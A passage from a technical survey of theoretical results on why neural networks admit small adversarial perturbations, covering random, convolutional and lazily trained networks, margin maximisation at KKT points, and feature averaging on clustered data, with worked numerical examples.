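Perpendicular inputs are about 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two, 53° after three and 5° after a hundred. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if a network has at least d³ layers of sufficient width, then with probability at least 0.9 its score is almost the same everywhere on the sphere and never changes sign. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that if both answers are common on the sphere, concentration of measure implies that small perturbations that change the answer exist at any depth. A single gradient step might no longer find them, because the score becomes rougher as depth increases.

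Montanari and Wu also removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. The function must be continuous and non-constant, and its derivative must exist and be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. The depth is constant, and every layer's width must grow with d. The perturbation has size ‖x‖/√d times a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly.

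The score changes because many small shifts that each lower it add up. In the two-layer network with k = 10,000 units, a positive score and a CIFAR-10-sized input, subtracting twice the gradient from x is a step of length 1.4. This shifts the input to each active unit by about 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score, plus a more or less random amount of about 0.026. Each unit enters the score with weight 0.01, so the systematic shifts of 5,000 active units lower the score by 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 1. The random shifts are individually larger, but they mostly cancel and change the score by only about 0.02.

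Montanari and Wu make this rigorous without a grid. The score and the active units at x depend on each weight vector w only through w·x. Once w·x is known, the part of w perpendicular to x is still random, so they can treat it as newly drawn and compute the distribution of the score after the step. Their argument requires the score to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction.

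*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) finds adversarial perturbations of order ‖x‖/√d even within suitable low-dimensional subspaces of the d-dimensional input space.

### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of the image. The weights are not independent across positions, so the proofs above do not carry over directly. Each position has several channels, such as the three colours of a photograph.

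*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a symmetry to prove that adversarial examples exist for these networks. Applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and rotating random weights doesn't change their distribution. A fixed input is therefore as likely as a random rotation of it to lie near a point where the network's output changes sign. If both signs are common among the rotations, an isoperimetric inequality implies that most of them lie near such a point. For ReLU networks, the result requires constant depth but has no upper limit on width. For activation functions with σ(−t) = −σ(t), only the first layer has to be convolutional and random.

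The bound depends on the number of channels c at each position. When σ(−t) = −σ(t), the perturbation's length is at most 10.9/√(c − 2) times the input's length, with probability 95%. With 128 channels and at least as many positions, the bound improves to about 9% of the input's length for an input without special structure. With four channels, the bound is several times the input's length, which is too large to be useful for ordinary photographs. The theorem also gives no method for finding the perturbation.

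In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the perturbation size to order ‖x‖/√N, where N is the number of values in the input, provided that most of those values are not close to zero. A single gradient step finds the perturbation with probability at least 95%. The main new idea is a bound on how far a random convolutional layer can stretch its input. They obtain it by splitting the input into spatial frequencies, which the layer handles separately.

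In exchange, the depth must be constant, and the number of channels may not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. Colour photographs have three channels regardless of size, so large enough photographs violate this condition.

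### From random weights to trained ones

At the start of training, a network's answers are unrelated to the labels, so a change to the input that flips an answer is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. The theorems also assume that the input is chosen before the weights are drawn, whereas training adjusts the weights to the examples. Vardi and colleagues therefore caution that properties of random networks may not hold in trained ones.

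Measurements suggest that training can make a network either much less stable or more stable. By the linear estimate, a quarter of fully connected random ReLU networks with 3,072 inputs change the sign of their output under a perturbation of at most 0.6% of the input's length. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Fawzi and colleagues attacked were about 30 times more fragile than that. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, using MNIST images rescaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found a perturbation a few units long that changed the network's answer, whereas a random network typically needs less than one unit. The attack may have missed shorter perturbations, so the trained networks may be less stable than this result suggests.

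Extending the theorems to trained networks would require proving that, after training, the network's score is still small compared with the gradient's length times the input's length, and that the gradient still barely changes over a small step. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear in this way. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove that two-layer ReLU networks do if their weights stay close to their starting values.

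In lazy training, a network has so many units that each needs to move only slightly to fit the data. Wang and colleagues use inputs of length 1 and starting weight vectors of length about √d, and let each of the m vectors move by at most C/√m. Since each unit enters the score with weight 1/√m, together the movements can change the score by as much as C, which may be enough to fit the labels. They can also change the gradient by about C, not counting the effect of a few units that switch on or off, which the proof bounds. But the gradient is initially about √(d/2) long, or 39 for CIFAR-10. With C = 1, training can raise a score from 0.71 to 1.71 and still leave the gradient about 38 long, so a step of 4.5% of the input's length flips the answer.

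Wang and colleagues conclude that, for any data on the sphere and with high probability over the starting weights, every network in this region has a robust error of at least 90% against perturbations of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Adversarial training therefore cannot bring the error below 90% unless it moves the weights out of the region. The same architecture may still contain a stable network. For example, if the two classes lie close to u and −u, where u has length 1, two units can compute the score u·x and the others can have zero weights. This network has a robust radius of almost 1, but reaching it from the starting weights requires moving nearly every weight vector by its whole length.

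The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If the constant is ignored, the lower limit for CIFAR-10 is over 200 million units and the upper limit is about a thousand, and no width satisfies both limits until d reaches about three million. Wang and colleagues' experiments support the conclusion at practical sizes. Accuracy under attack dropped sharply at perturbations of order 1/√d and improved when they allowed the weights to move further from their starting values.

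Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, also find that lazy training can make a network less stable if its random starting weights have the wrong scale. They study labels given by a quadratic function of the input, with unlimited examples, so a shortage of data cannot be the cause.

These results do not cover networks whose weights move far during training. An explanation for those networks has to come from the weights that gradient descent reaches. Vardi and colleagues prove instability for gradient flow regardless of the starting weights.

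## How margin maximisation leads gradient descent to unstable networks

Gradient descent keeps changing a network after the network classifies every training example correctly. The logistic loss of a correct answer is small but never zero, so the weights keep growing, and the direction of their growth depends increasingly on the examples with the lowest scores. Mathematicians can describe the final direction without following each step of training. Vardi and colleagues used this description to prove the result from the first section, that gradient flow approaches an unstable network when the training points are nearly perpendicular.

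### Where the weights go once the data are fitted

Let q = yN(x) be the score of an example, counted as positive when the answer is right. The exponential loss e^(−q) is almost equal to the logistic loss when q is large, and it is easier to work with. Under gradient flow, the list θ of all weights and biases moves with velocity

e^(−q₁) y₁∇N(x₁) + … + e^(−qₘ) yₘ∇N(xₘ),

where ∇N(xᵢ) is the gradient of the score at xᵢ with respect to the weights. An example with a score of 5 enters this sum with a factor of 0.0067, about 150 times the factor for a score of 10. If the weights grow until both scores have doubled, the ratio rises to 22,000. Late in training, the examples with the smallest scores therefore supply nearly all the movement. By then the weights have far outgrown their starting values, so θ itself is nearly parallel to a sum of this kind.

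Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, turned this rough argument into a theorem. It refers to the maximum-margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Finding the shortest θ that gives every example a score of at least 1 is equivalent to fixing the length of θ and making the smallest score as large as possible. That smallest score, adjusted for the length of θ, is called the normalised margin.

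A KKT point of this problem (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) is a θ that meets all the constraints and for which there are numbers λ₁, …, λₘ ≥ 0 with

θ = λ₁y₁∇N(x₁) + … + λₘyₘ∇N(xₘ),  and λᵢ = 0 whenever yᵢN(xᵢ) > 1.

At such a point, no small change to the weights shortens them, to first order, while keeping every score at 1 or above.

The theorem states that gradient flow with the logistic or exponential loss converges in direction to a KKT point. The loss must at some time be low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. The network must also be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive number α multiplies every score by a fixed power of α. For a two-layer ReLU network with biases in its hidden layer, the factor is α². Rescaling the weights does not change the network's classifications, so its stability depends only on the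 direction of θ. Lyu and Li proved that any direction to which the weights keep returning is the direction of a KKT point. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the weights converge to a single direction.

A KKT point need not solve the maximum-margin problem. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) gives an example where gradient flow has at least a fixed positive probability of converging to a suboptimal KKT point. Vardi and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that, for their data, every KKT point is unstable.

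### A stable network with one unit per point

Their data are m points of length √d, and the inner product of any two different points is at most cd in size, for some c below 1. The stable network has one unit for each point, like the smooth fit in the section on parameters. Unit j has output weight yⱼ and receives the input

2xⱼ·x / (d(1 − c)) − (1 + c)/(1 − c).

At xⱼ the inner product is d, so the unit's input is (2 − 1 − c)/(1 − c) = 1. At any other training point, the unit's input is at most (2c − 1 − c)/(1 − c) = −1. Each training point therefore turns on only its own unit, and its score equals its label.

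The weight vector of each unit has length 2/(√d(1 − c)), so a perturbation shorter than (1 − c)√d/2 changes every unit's input by less than 1. That is too little to turn the point's own unit off or any other unit on, so the answer stays correct. (Vardi and colleagues state the result for perturbations half this size.) No classifier can tolerate much larger perturbations, because the points are at most 2√d apart.

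This construction also works for large training sets. With high probability, random points on the sphere satisfy the condition with c = ½, even if the number of points is a large power of d, as long as d is large enough. However, the network needs at least as many units as there are points.

### Ten thousand perpendicular points

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict between margin and stability with points on the coordinate axes. In d = 10,000 dimensions, for example, point i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. The first 5,000 points have label +1 and the others have label −1.

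Here c = 0, and unit j of the stable network computes max(0, 0.02t − 1), where t is the jth coordinate of the input. This network withstands every perturbation shorter than 50. Points with opposite labels are 141 apart, so no classifier could withstand perturbations longer than 71 at every point.

A second network has no biases, and its unit j computes max(0, 0.01t). It also scores every training point +1 or −1, matching its label. But at each training point the other 9,999 units are at the bend of the ReLU function, where any increase in input turns them on. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 negative-class coordinates of a positive point makes each negative unit output 0.0004, and together these outputs lower the score from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 0.04 × √5000 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83, and a perturbation just over half as long in the same direction already flips the answer.

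Both networks satisfy the constraints of the maximum-margin problem, so we can compare their squared weights directly.

| | Stable network | Network without biases |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | 10,000 × 0.02² = 4 | 10,000 × 0.01² = 1 |
| Biases | 10,000 × 1² = 10,000 | 0 |
| Output weights | 10,000 × 1² = 10,000 | 10,000 × 1² = 10,000 |
| Total ‖θ‖² | 2d + 4 = 20,004 | d + 1 = 10,001 |
| Perturbation | Safe below 50 | Score reversed at 2.83 |

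Margin maximisation favours the fragile network even more strongly than the table shows. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to every unit of the fragile network reduces its total from 10,001 to 200. The same rescaling doesn't help the stable network, because its biases would grow with the incoming weights. Two units are even enough to separate the classes, one adding up the positive class's coordinates and the other the negative class's. With suitably scaled weights, their total is only 2.8, and a perturbation slightly longer than 1 flips the network's answer.

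### Why the intuition from linear classifiers fails

For a linear classifier w·x, maximising the margin also maximises stability. The robust radius is the size of the score divided by ‖w‖, so if every score must be at least 1 in size, the shortest w gives the largest guaranteed radius. On the 10,000 perpendicular points, the shortest w has entries of 0.01 and −0.01, so ‖w‖ = 1 and the robust radius is 1. No linear classifier can do better on these points, and the ReLU network without biases hardly improves on it.

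In a two-layer network, ‖θ‖ includes the weights of every unit, whereas the robust radius at a point depends on the units that are on there and those that a small perturbation can turn on. The stable network has a large radius because its biases keep the other units off, and these biases make up half of ‖θ‖². In this example, a bias adds far more to ‖θ‖² than a first-layer weight with an effect of the same size. A bias of −1 adds 1, whereas a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 and still produces an output of 1, because it acts on a coordinate of size 100.

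Lyu and Li suggested in 2019 that longer training might make networks more stable, because the normalised margin of a fully connected ReLU network is a lower bound on its robust radius at the training points. The bound is correct but can be extremely weak. In the example, it guarantees a radius of 1/20,004 for the stable network, whose true radius is 50, and 1/10,001 for the network without biases, whose true radius is 1.4. The bound is therefore twice as large for the network whose true radius is 35 times smaller.

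Lyu and Li observed that longer training noticeably improved ℓ2 stability on both training and test images. This is compatible with the example, since training can make a network more stable and still leave it far less stable than the best network available.

### One vector that flips every training example

The example compares only a few networks. Theorem 4.1 of Vardi and colleagues covers every two-layer ReLU network whose weights are a KKT point. Let p be the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different training points, and let s be the smaller class's share of the examples. All points have length √d, and their number must satisfy

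m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Then there is a vector

z = η(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ),

a multiple η of the label-weighted sum of the training points, that reverses every example. Subtracting z from any positive example takes its score to −1 or below, and adding z to any negative example takes its score to +1 or above. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m)/s.

The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training fits the data. The vector z depends only on the training set, so the same perturbation works on all of these networks (a later section compares this with perturbations that transfer between real networks).

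More training points make the perturbation shorter. When the points are nearly perpendicular, the sum in z has length about √(md), which grows like √m, while its effect on the score grows like m. This is why a perturbation whose length does not grow with d is enough in the case from the first section, where m is proportional to d and p stays bounded. For about √d/log d random points on the sphere, z has length of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

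The illustration uses 10,000 points, but the theorem allows at most 3,333 perpendicular points in 10,000 dimensions. For 3,332 such points, half of each class, the values of η in the proof give z a length of 8.7. The stable network for the same points still withstands any perturbation shorter than 50.

The result is much weaker for random points. In 10,000 dimensions, the condition allows only about a dozen points, and z in the proof then has a length of around 200, which is more than the distance between the points. The bound is therefore uninformative for inputs the size of ordinary photographs, and it falls below the stable network's radius only when d reaches several million.

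### How the proof works

For a two-layer network, we can write the KKT condition separately for each unit j, with incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and output weight vⱼ:

wⱼ = vⱼ(λ₁y₁s₁ⱼx₁ + … + λₘyₘsₘⱼxₘ)

bⱼ = vⱼ(λ₁y₁s₁ⱼ + … + λₘyₘsₘⱼ).

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j is on at xᵢ and 0 if it is off. If the unit is exactly at its bend, sᵢⱼ can be any number between 0 and 1. So every weight vector is a combination of training points, and the same coefficients determine the bias. This rules out the stable network in the example. Its weight vector for unit j is 0.0002xⱼ, so the second equation would require a bias of +0.0002, but the actual bias is −1.

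The proof first shows that every training example has a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. Suppose some example scored higher. Its λ would be zero, so it would not appear in any weight vector, and its score would come entirely from its small inner products with other points. That score could exceed 1 only if some other point had a large coefficient. But that point's inner product with itself is d, so a large coefficient would push its own score above 1. Its λ would then also have to be zero, which contradicts its having a large coefficient.

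Next, consider what happens to the units when we subtract z from a positive example. The inner product of wⱼ with the label-weighted sum is vⱼ times

λ₁s₁ⱼ(d + cross terms) + … + λₘsₘⱼ(d + cross terms),

where d is the inner product of a point with itself and the cross terms in each bracket add up to at least −mp. The limit on m keeps mp below d, so every bracket is positive. Subtracting z therefore never raises the input to a unit with a positive output weight, and never lowers the input to a unit with a negative one. Neither change can increase the score.

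It remains to show that the negative units lower the score by at least 2. Some of them may be off at the example, and raising the input of such a unit has no effect until it turns on. This delay protects the stable network. At a KKT point, however, the input of a unit that is off cannot be far below zero. The input is a sum of biases and inner products with other points, and it is below zero by at most p + 1 times the unit's total coefficient, |vⱼ|(λ₁s₁ⱼ + … + λₘsₘⱼ). Moving by η times the label-weighted sum raises the input by at least η(d − mp) times the same total. A first step with η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − mp) therefore raises the input of every negative unit to at least zero.

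From there, any further movement lowers the score. The negative units must give each negative example a score of −1, which sets a minimum for their coefficients and so for how fast the score falls. The second step, η₂, is set large enough to lower the score by 2. For the 3,332 perpendicular points, the first step has length 0.6 and the second has length 8.1.

### Experiments beyond the theorem's limits

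Vardi and colleagues tested networks on randomly labelled points drawn at random from the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, with d ranging from 100 to 1,000. The number of points was m = d^α, with α equal to 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5, so at d = 1,000 it ranged from about 32 to about 32,000. Each network had 1,000 hidden units, and they repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

They raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and stopped when the exponential loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, so the smallest score was at least 69. They counted an example as on the margin if its score was within 10% of the smallest. All examples were on the margin for α = 0.5, and at least 92% were on it for the larger training sets. In every case, a single vector along the label-weighted sum of the margin examples, with length far below √d, flipped the network's predictions on all of them.

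A second experiment, with as many points as dimensions, varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units. The perturbation length needed to flip all the margin examples hardly changed. At d = 1,000, the widest network had about eight million parameters, eight times the nd that the law of robustness requires. It also had enough units for the construction with one unit per point. The network was therefore large enough for a stable fit, but gradient descent still reached an unstable one.

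The runs with the most data have 32,000 points but only 1,000 units, too few for the network that uses one unit per point. These runs show that the perturbation from the theorem still works far outside the theorem's assumptions, but not that training produced an unstable network when a stable one of the same size existed.

### Few points, trained for a very long time

Vardi and colleagues extend the theorem to larger training sets by applying its conditions only to the examples that lie exactly on the margin. There can then be any number of other examples, and they can be clustered, but the theorem guarantees perturbations only for the examples on the margin. The extension does not explain their experiments, in which nearly all the random points were on the margin. They conjecture that the limit on m is an artefact of the proof.

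They also regard the assumption that all points have length √d as mostly technical, and expect points of roughly equal length to behave similarly. The proof does depend on the scale, however. If we shrink the points to length 1, a bias no longer has to be larger than the other weights to have the same effect, and the condition on m cannot be satisfied.

The theorem concerns stability only at the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument to new inputs for clustered data. The next section covers this extension.

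The KKT description also applies only in the limit of infinite training time. Lyu and Li proved that for a homogeneous network of order two, the norm of the weights grows like the square root of the logarithm of the training time. Doubling the norm therefore means raising the training time to the fourth power, for example from 10⁴ steps to 10¹⁶.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed margin maximisation in a network with two ReLU units and two training points, −1 and 1. Here it leads to the most stable boundary possible, halfway between the points. With the usual starting biases of zero, the boundary starts there, but training moves it away and then brings it back at a rate of only 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. The position of the boundary is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant set by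 the starting weights and whose denominator grows like ln t. The constant was at least 1 in more than 10% of the successful runs, so coming within 0.01 of the best boundary in those runs requires a denominator of about 100. That would take more than 10⁴⁴ steps at the paper's step size of 0.05.

Slow convergence weakens any prediction based on the limit, because a network trained for a few hours may still be far from its KKT point. Vardi and colleagues got closer to this point in their experiments by rapidly increasing the learning rate. *Feature Averaging* (2024) avoids relying on the limit by analysing gradient descent over a finite time, again for clustered data.

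*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) removes the restrictions on the number of points and the training time, and its result also covers new inputs. The proof instead assumes that all inputs lie in a linear subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions than the full space, and that only the first layer is trained. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. That part makes the score change quickly in directions in which the data never vary.

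For example, 216 directions capture 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images. If the images lay entirely within those directions and half the units were on, the gradient perpendicular to the data would have a length of at least 0.48. By the linear estimate, a perturbation of length about 4 would then cancel a score of 2, while the inputs have length about 55. The theorem that proves the answer actually changes has a stricter condition, which these numbers satisfy only if the network has at most eight hidden units.

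This instability has a different cause from the one in Theorem 4.1. The vector z is a combination of training points, whereas the perturbations of Melamed and colleagues are perpendicular to all of them and depend on the starting weights. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights, or a sufficiently large penalty on the size of the weights, make the network more stable in those directions. At a KKT point the perpendicular part of the weights is zero, but z still flips the network's classification of the training examples.

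### Other architectures and training methods

Vardi and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to deeper networks. The KKT description covers any depth, but it requires homogeneity, which in deeper networks rules out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, and most biases. Ji and Telgarsky nevertheless saw the normalised scores settle in a DenseNet, an image classifier that has both. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the KKT result to a class of networks that are not homogeneous. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) replaces gradient flow with discrete steps, including steps based on random subsets of the data if the step size shrinks towards zero.

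A different training method can maximise a different margin. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves a KKT result for steepest descent in any norm, where the maximum-margin problem measures the length of the weights in that norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies these two optimisers in the same way, but its smoothness assumption excludes ReLU. For Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight separately, *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that the margin it maximises depends on how the learning rate changes during training. Theorem 4.1 uses the Euclidean length of the weights throughout, so it does not automatically carry over to these methods. Vardi and colleagues ask whether some other optimiser might be implicitly biased towards stable networks.

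Min and Vidal (2025) prove in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that replacing ReLU with a polynomial version lets gradient flow find an optimally stable classifier for certain clustered data, without adversarial training.

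## How gradient descent averages features in clustered data

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues limits the number of training points and concerns stability only at those points. Clustered data remove both restrictions, because one cluster can supply any number of training examples and new inputs come from the same clusters. Researchers have also found that, on such data, each unit of the unstable network responds to an average of many clusters, although a network with a separate unit for each cluster would be far more stable.

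### Ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions

Take k vectors μ₁, …, μₖ in d dimensions, each of length √d and all perpendicular to one another. These are the cluster centres, and each belongs to class +1 or class −1. An input is a randomly chosen centre plus noise,

x = μⱼ + ξ,

where each coordinate of ξ is an independent normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner sees x and its class, but not which cluster x came from. The even digits are a rough real example, since one class contains the clusters 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

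Suppose there are ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, five in each class. The centres have length 55.4 and lie 78.4 apart. The noise is about as long as a centre, but it spreads over all 3,072 directions, so its component along any one centre is typically about 1. An input therefore has a component of about 55.4 along its own centre and close to zero along the other nine, which makes the clusters easy to tell apart.

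In their 2025 paper on gradient flow, Min and Vidal prove that no classifier can withstand all perturbations of length √(d/2), or 39.2 here, which is half the distance between two centres. At that size every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% on these data. They also prove that the best classifier for unperturbed inputs, which in effect returns the class of the nearest centre, comes close to this limit. For the ten clusters, their bound guarantees that it is right on 95% of new inputs under every perturbation of length up to 29. (They scale the centres to length 1, and the figures here convert their results.)

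A two-layer ReLU network can also be stable. Frei and colleagues use a version of the previous section's stable network, with one unit for each cluster instead of each point. Up to scaling, the unit computes

max(0, μⱼ·x − d/2),

and its output weight has the sign of the cluster's class. At its own centre the unit receives d/2, and at every other centre it receives −d/2 and stays off. To turn off the active unit, an attacker has to remove half of its centre from the input, which takes a perturbation of length √d/2 = 27.7, give or take the noise. The radius they prove is √d/8, and *Feature Averaging* raises it to √d/3.

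### The attack along the averaged centres

Now consider a network with only two units. Let S₊ be the sum of the positive class's centres and S₋ the sum of the negative class's, and let

f(x) = max(0, S₊·x) − max(0, S₋·x).

Each sum is the average of its class's centres multiplied by their number, so each unit points along the average of its class. At an input from a positive cluster, S₊·x is about d = 3,072, because the input's own centre contributes d and the other four contribute almost nothing. S₋·x is close to zero. The noise typically shifts each value by √(5d) = 124, so the network almost never makes a mistake.

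An attacker can subtract a small multiple t of every positive centre and add the same multiple of every negative one. This lowers S₊·x by 5td and raises S₋·x by 5td. At t = 0.1 both equal d/2, and the score is zero. With k clusters the required multiple is 1/k. The perturbation then consists of k perpendicular pieces, each of length √d/k, so its total length is

√k × √d/k = √(d/k).

For the ten clusters this is 17.5, and the noise moves the exact figure for a new input by about 1 in either direction.

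The same perturbation does not change the answer of the network with one unit per cluster. It lowers the active unit's input from 0.5d to 0.4d and raises the inputs of the five negative units from −0.5d to −0.4d, so those units stay off. In the averaged network, all ten pieces of the perturbation change the score. Their combined effect grows like k and their combined length only like √k, as with the vector z in the previous section. The best possible radius is √(k/2) times that of the averaged network, which is 2.2 times for ten clusters and 22 times for a thousand.

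### What gradient flow reaches in the limit

Using the KKT description from the previous section, Frei and colleagues prove that gradient flow on these data approaches a network that classifies almost every new input correctly, but that a perturbation of order √(d/k) along S₊ − S₋ flips almost every answer. As in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, this holds for any width and starting weights as long as training fits the examples, and the same vector, up to sign, flips the answers of all these networks. Here the vector also works on new inputs.

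The theorem holds with about k(ln d)² training examples, or 645 for the ten clusters, which is enough for each cluster to appear in the training set. Even a network with far more weights than examples does not overfit here, and a larger training set does not remove the instability.

When the clusters are tight, a stable classifier is also easy to construct from the training examples. If the noise has length of order 1, inputs from the same cluster are close together and inputs from different clusters are far apart. Copying the label of the nearest training example is then accurate and stable to perturbations of order √d. This rule failed on the concentric spheres described earlier, but here it is much more stable than the trained network.

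The cluster centres need only be nearly perpendicular, but the theorem's explicit condition requires a very high dimension. For ten clusters with exactly perpendicular centres and noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, it requires about 51 million dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, noise of that standard deviation has a length of about 55, but ten clusters meet the condition only if the length is at most about 0.9.

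### How the average forms during training

The theorem of Frei and colleagues shows that a certain perturbation works, but it does not determine the network's weights. Li, Pan, Lyu and Li determine them in *Feature Averaging* by following gradient descent from very small random weights. Half of their network's units have a positive output weight and half a negative one, and training adjusts only the first layer. After a finite number of steps, the weights of every positive unit are close to λS₊/d and those of every negative unit are close to λS₋/d, where λ grows during training and is the same for all units. The biases stay negligible. The trained network is therefore close to the averaged network above, repeated many times.

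At each step, gradient descent adds to a positive unit's weights a multiple of every positive example that turns the unit on, and subtracts a multiple of every negative example that does. The starting weights are random, and the noise in the data ensures that some examples from each positive cluster turn the unit on. The first step therefore adds a little of every positive centre, which is enough to outweigh the small starting weights. From then on, every positive example turns on every positive unit. Negative examples push each positive unit away from their centres until they no longer turn it on.

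The unit now learns from all five positive clusters, and the logistic loss keeps its weights from favouring one of them. Examples with lower scores change the weights more. An example with a score of 1 has more than twice the effect of one with a score of 2, so the gap between their scores shrinks. Since the scores stay nearly equal and the clusters have similar numbers of examples, each centre has nearly the same coefficient in the weights.

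The result holds after finitely many steps, so it avoids the slow convergence that Smorodinsky and colleagues found for margin maximisation. But its other conditions are extreme. Ignoring constants, it requires d ≥ k¹⁰ and at least k⁷ examples, which for ten clusters means ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. The learning rate can be at most 1/d², and the number of steps must be at least the inverse of the learning rate, so training must take at least k²⁰ steps. The theorem also limits the number of steps to about e^√k. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, no number of steps satisfies both limits until k reaches about 46,000 and d exceeds 10⁴⁶. *Feature Averaging* says that its conditions were chosen to simplify the calculations and may not be the tightest possible.

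Its experiments support this. With ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 examples and only 100 training steps, each unit's weights made nearly the same angle with all five centres of its class. The result was the same with 50,000 examples, and also when the centres were not quite perpendicular or had unequal lengths. However, averaging depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights.

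Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured that gradient flow from small random weights approaches the averaged network, up to a scaling factor that does not affect its classifications. In their test, with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 units, every unit with large weights lined up with one of the two class averages. *Feature Averaging* proves the conjecture in a slightly different setting, since Min and Vidal also train the network's output weights.

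### Labels for the clusters

Training with two-class labels does not push a unit to distinguish between clusters of the same class. *Feature Averaging* therefore also studies training with labels that name the cluster. The network then has k outputs, each with its own small group of units, and softmax converts these outputs into a probability for each cluster. For the original two-class task, the network compares the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative clusters.

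Under similar assumptions, gradient descent aligns each output's units with that output's own centre (Theorem 4.7 in the paper). An output that also responded to another cluster of the same class would lower the probability of the correct label for that cluster, so training reduces this response. The resulting two-class answer is stable to perturbations of order √d. The proof gives a radius of √d/10, or 5.5 in the example, but this bound is loose. If each output were exactly proportional to μⱼ·x, the network would in effect choose the nearest centre and withstand perturbations up to about 39.

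Finer labels do not by themselves force a network to separate the clusters. Proposition 4.8 gives a counterexample in which output j computes

max(0, (μⱼ + sum of all centres in the class of j)·x).

At a centre, the correct output is 2d, the other four outputs of that class are d, and the five outputs of the opposite class are zero. The correct output leads by d = 3,072, so the loss is nearly zero and the network identifies every cluster correctly. But each output still contains its whole class average. A perturbation of length 2√d/√(k + 6) changes the two-class answer. This length is 27.7 for ten clusters and shrinks like √(d/k) as the number of clusters, k, grows. With a thousand clusters, this network is about 11 times less stable than the nearest-centre rule.

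Both the stable and the unstable network fit the k cluster labels, so the labels alone don't explain why training produces the stable one. The theorem also relies on the implicit bias of gradient descent from small initial weights. With two labels instead of k, the same bias leads to an unstable network.

Adversarial training also separates the clusters to some extent. In *Feature Averaging*'s experiments on the ten artificial clusters, it worked best with perturbations of length 40, just above the theoretical limit of 39.2. The units became more specialised than after ordinary training, but less so than after training with cluster labels, which also made the network slightly more stable.

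### An activation that favours single clusters

Min and Vidal keep the two-class labels and change the unit instead. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, with exponent p outputs

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For inputs of length 1, the unit's output is the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. The unit therefore responds weakly to inputs that point in a rather different direction from its weights. With p = 1, it is an ordinary ReLU unit.

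While the weights are small, gradient flow mainly changes their direction. For a positive unit, it increases the sum of cosᵖ over the positive centres that turn the unit on, minus the same sum for the negative centres. The average of five perpendicular centres has a cosine of 1/√5 = 0.447 with each of them. A direction along one centre has a cosine of 1 with that centre and 0 with the others. We can use these cosines to compare the sums for the two directions at different exponents p.

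| Exponent p | Sum for the average of five centres | Sum for a single centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 2.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 |

A ReLU unit gains more by pointing at the average of the cluster centres than at a single centre. The opposite holds when p is above 2, and at p = 2 the two gains are equal for any number of centres.

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved only part of this account and conjectured that training with p of 3 or slightly more leads each unit to a single cluster centre. In 2025, they proved the conjecture for every p above 2. With such p, gradient flow reaches a network that withstands perturbations of length close to the limit of √(d/2).

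The proof requires tight clusters and uses the squared error instead of the logistic loss. Each starting weight vector must also either be clearly closer to one centre of its class than to the others or point clearly away from all of them. Random weights in high dimensions do not meet this condition because they are nearly perpendicular to every centre. In experiments, random starting weights led to the same stable network, but the units took longer to line up with the centres.

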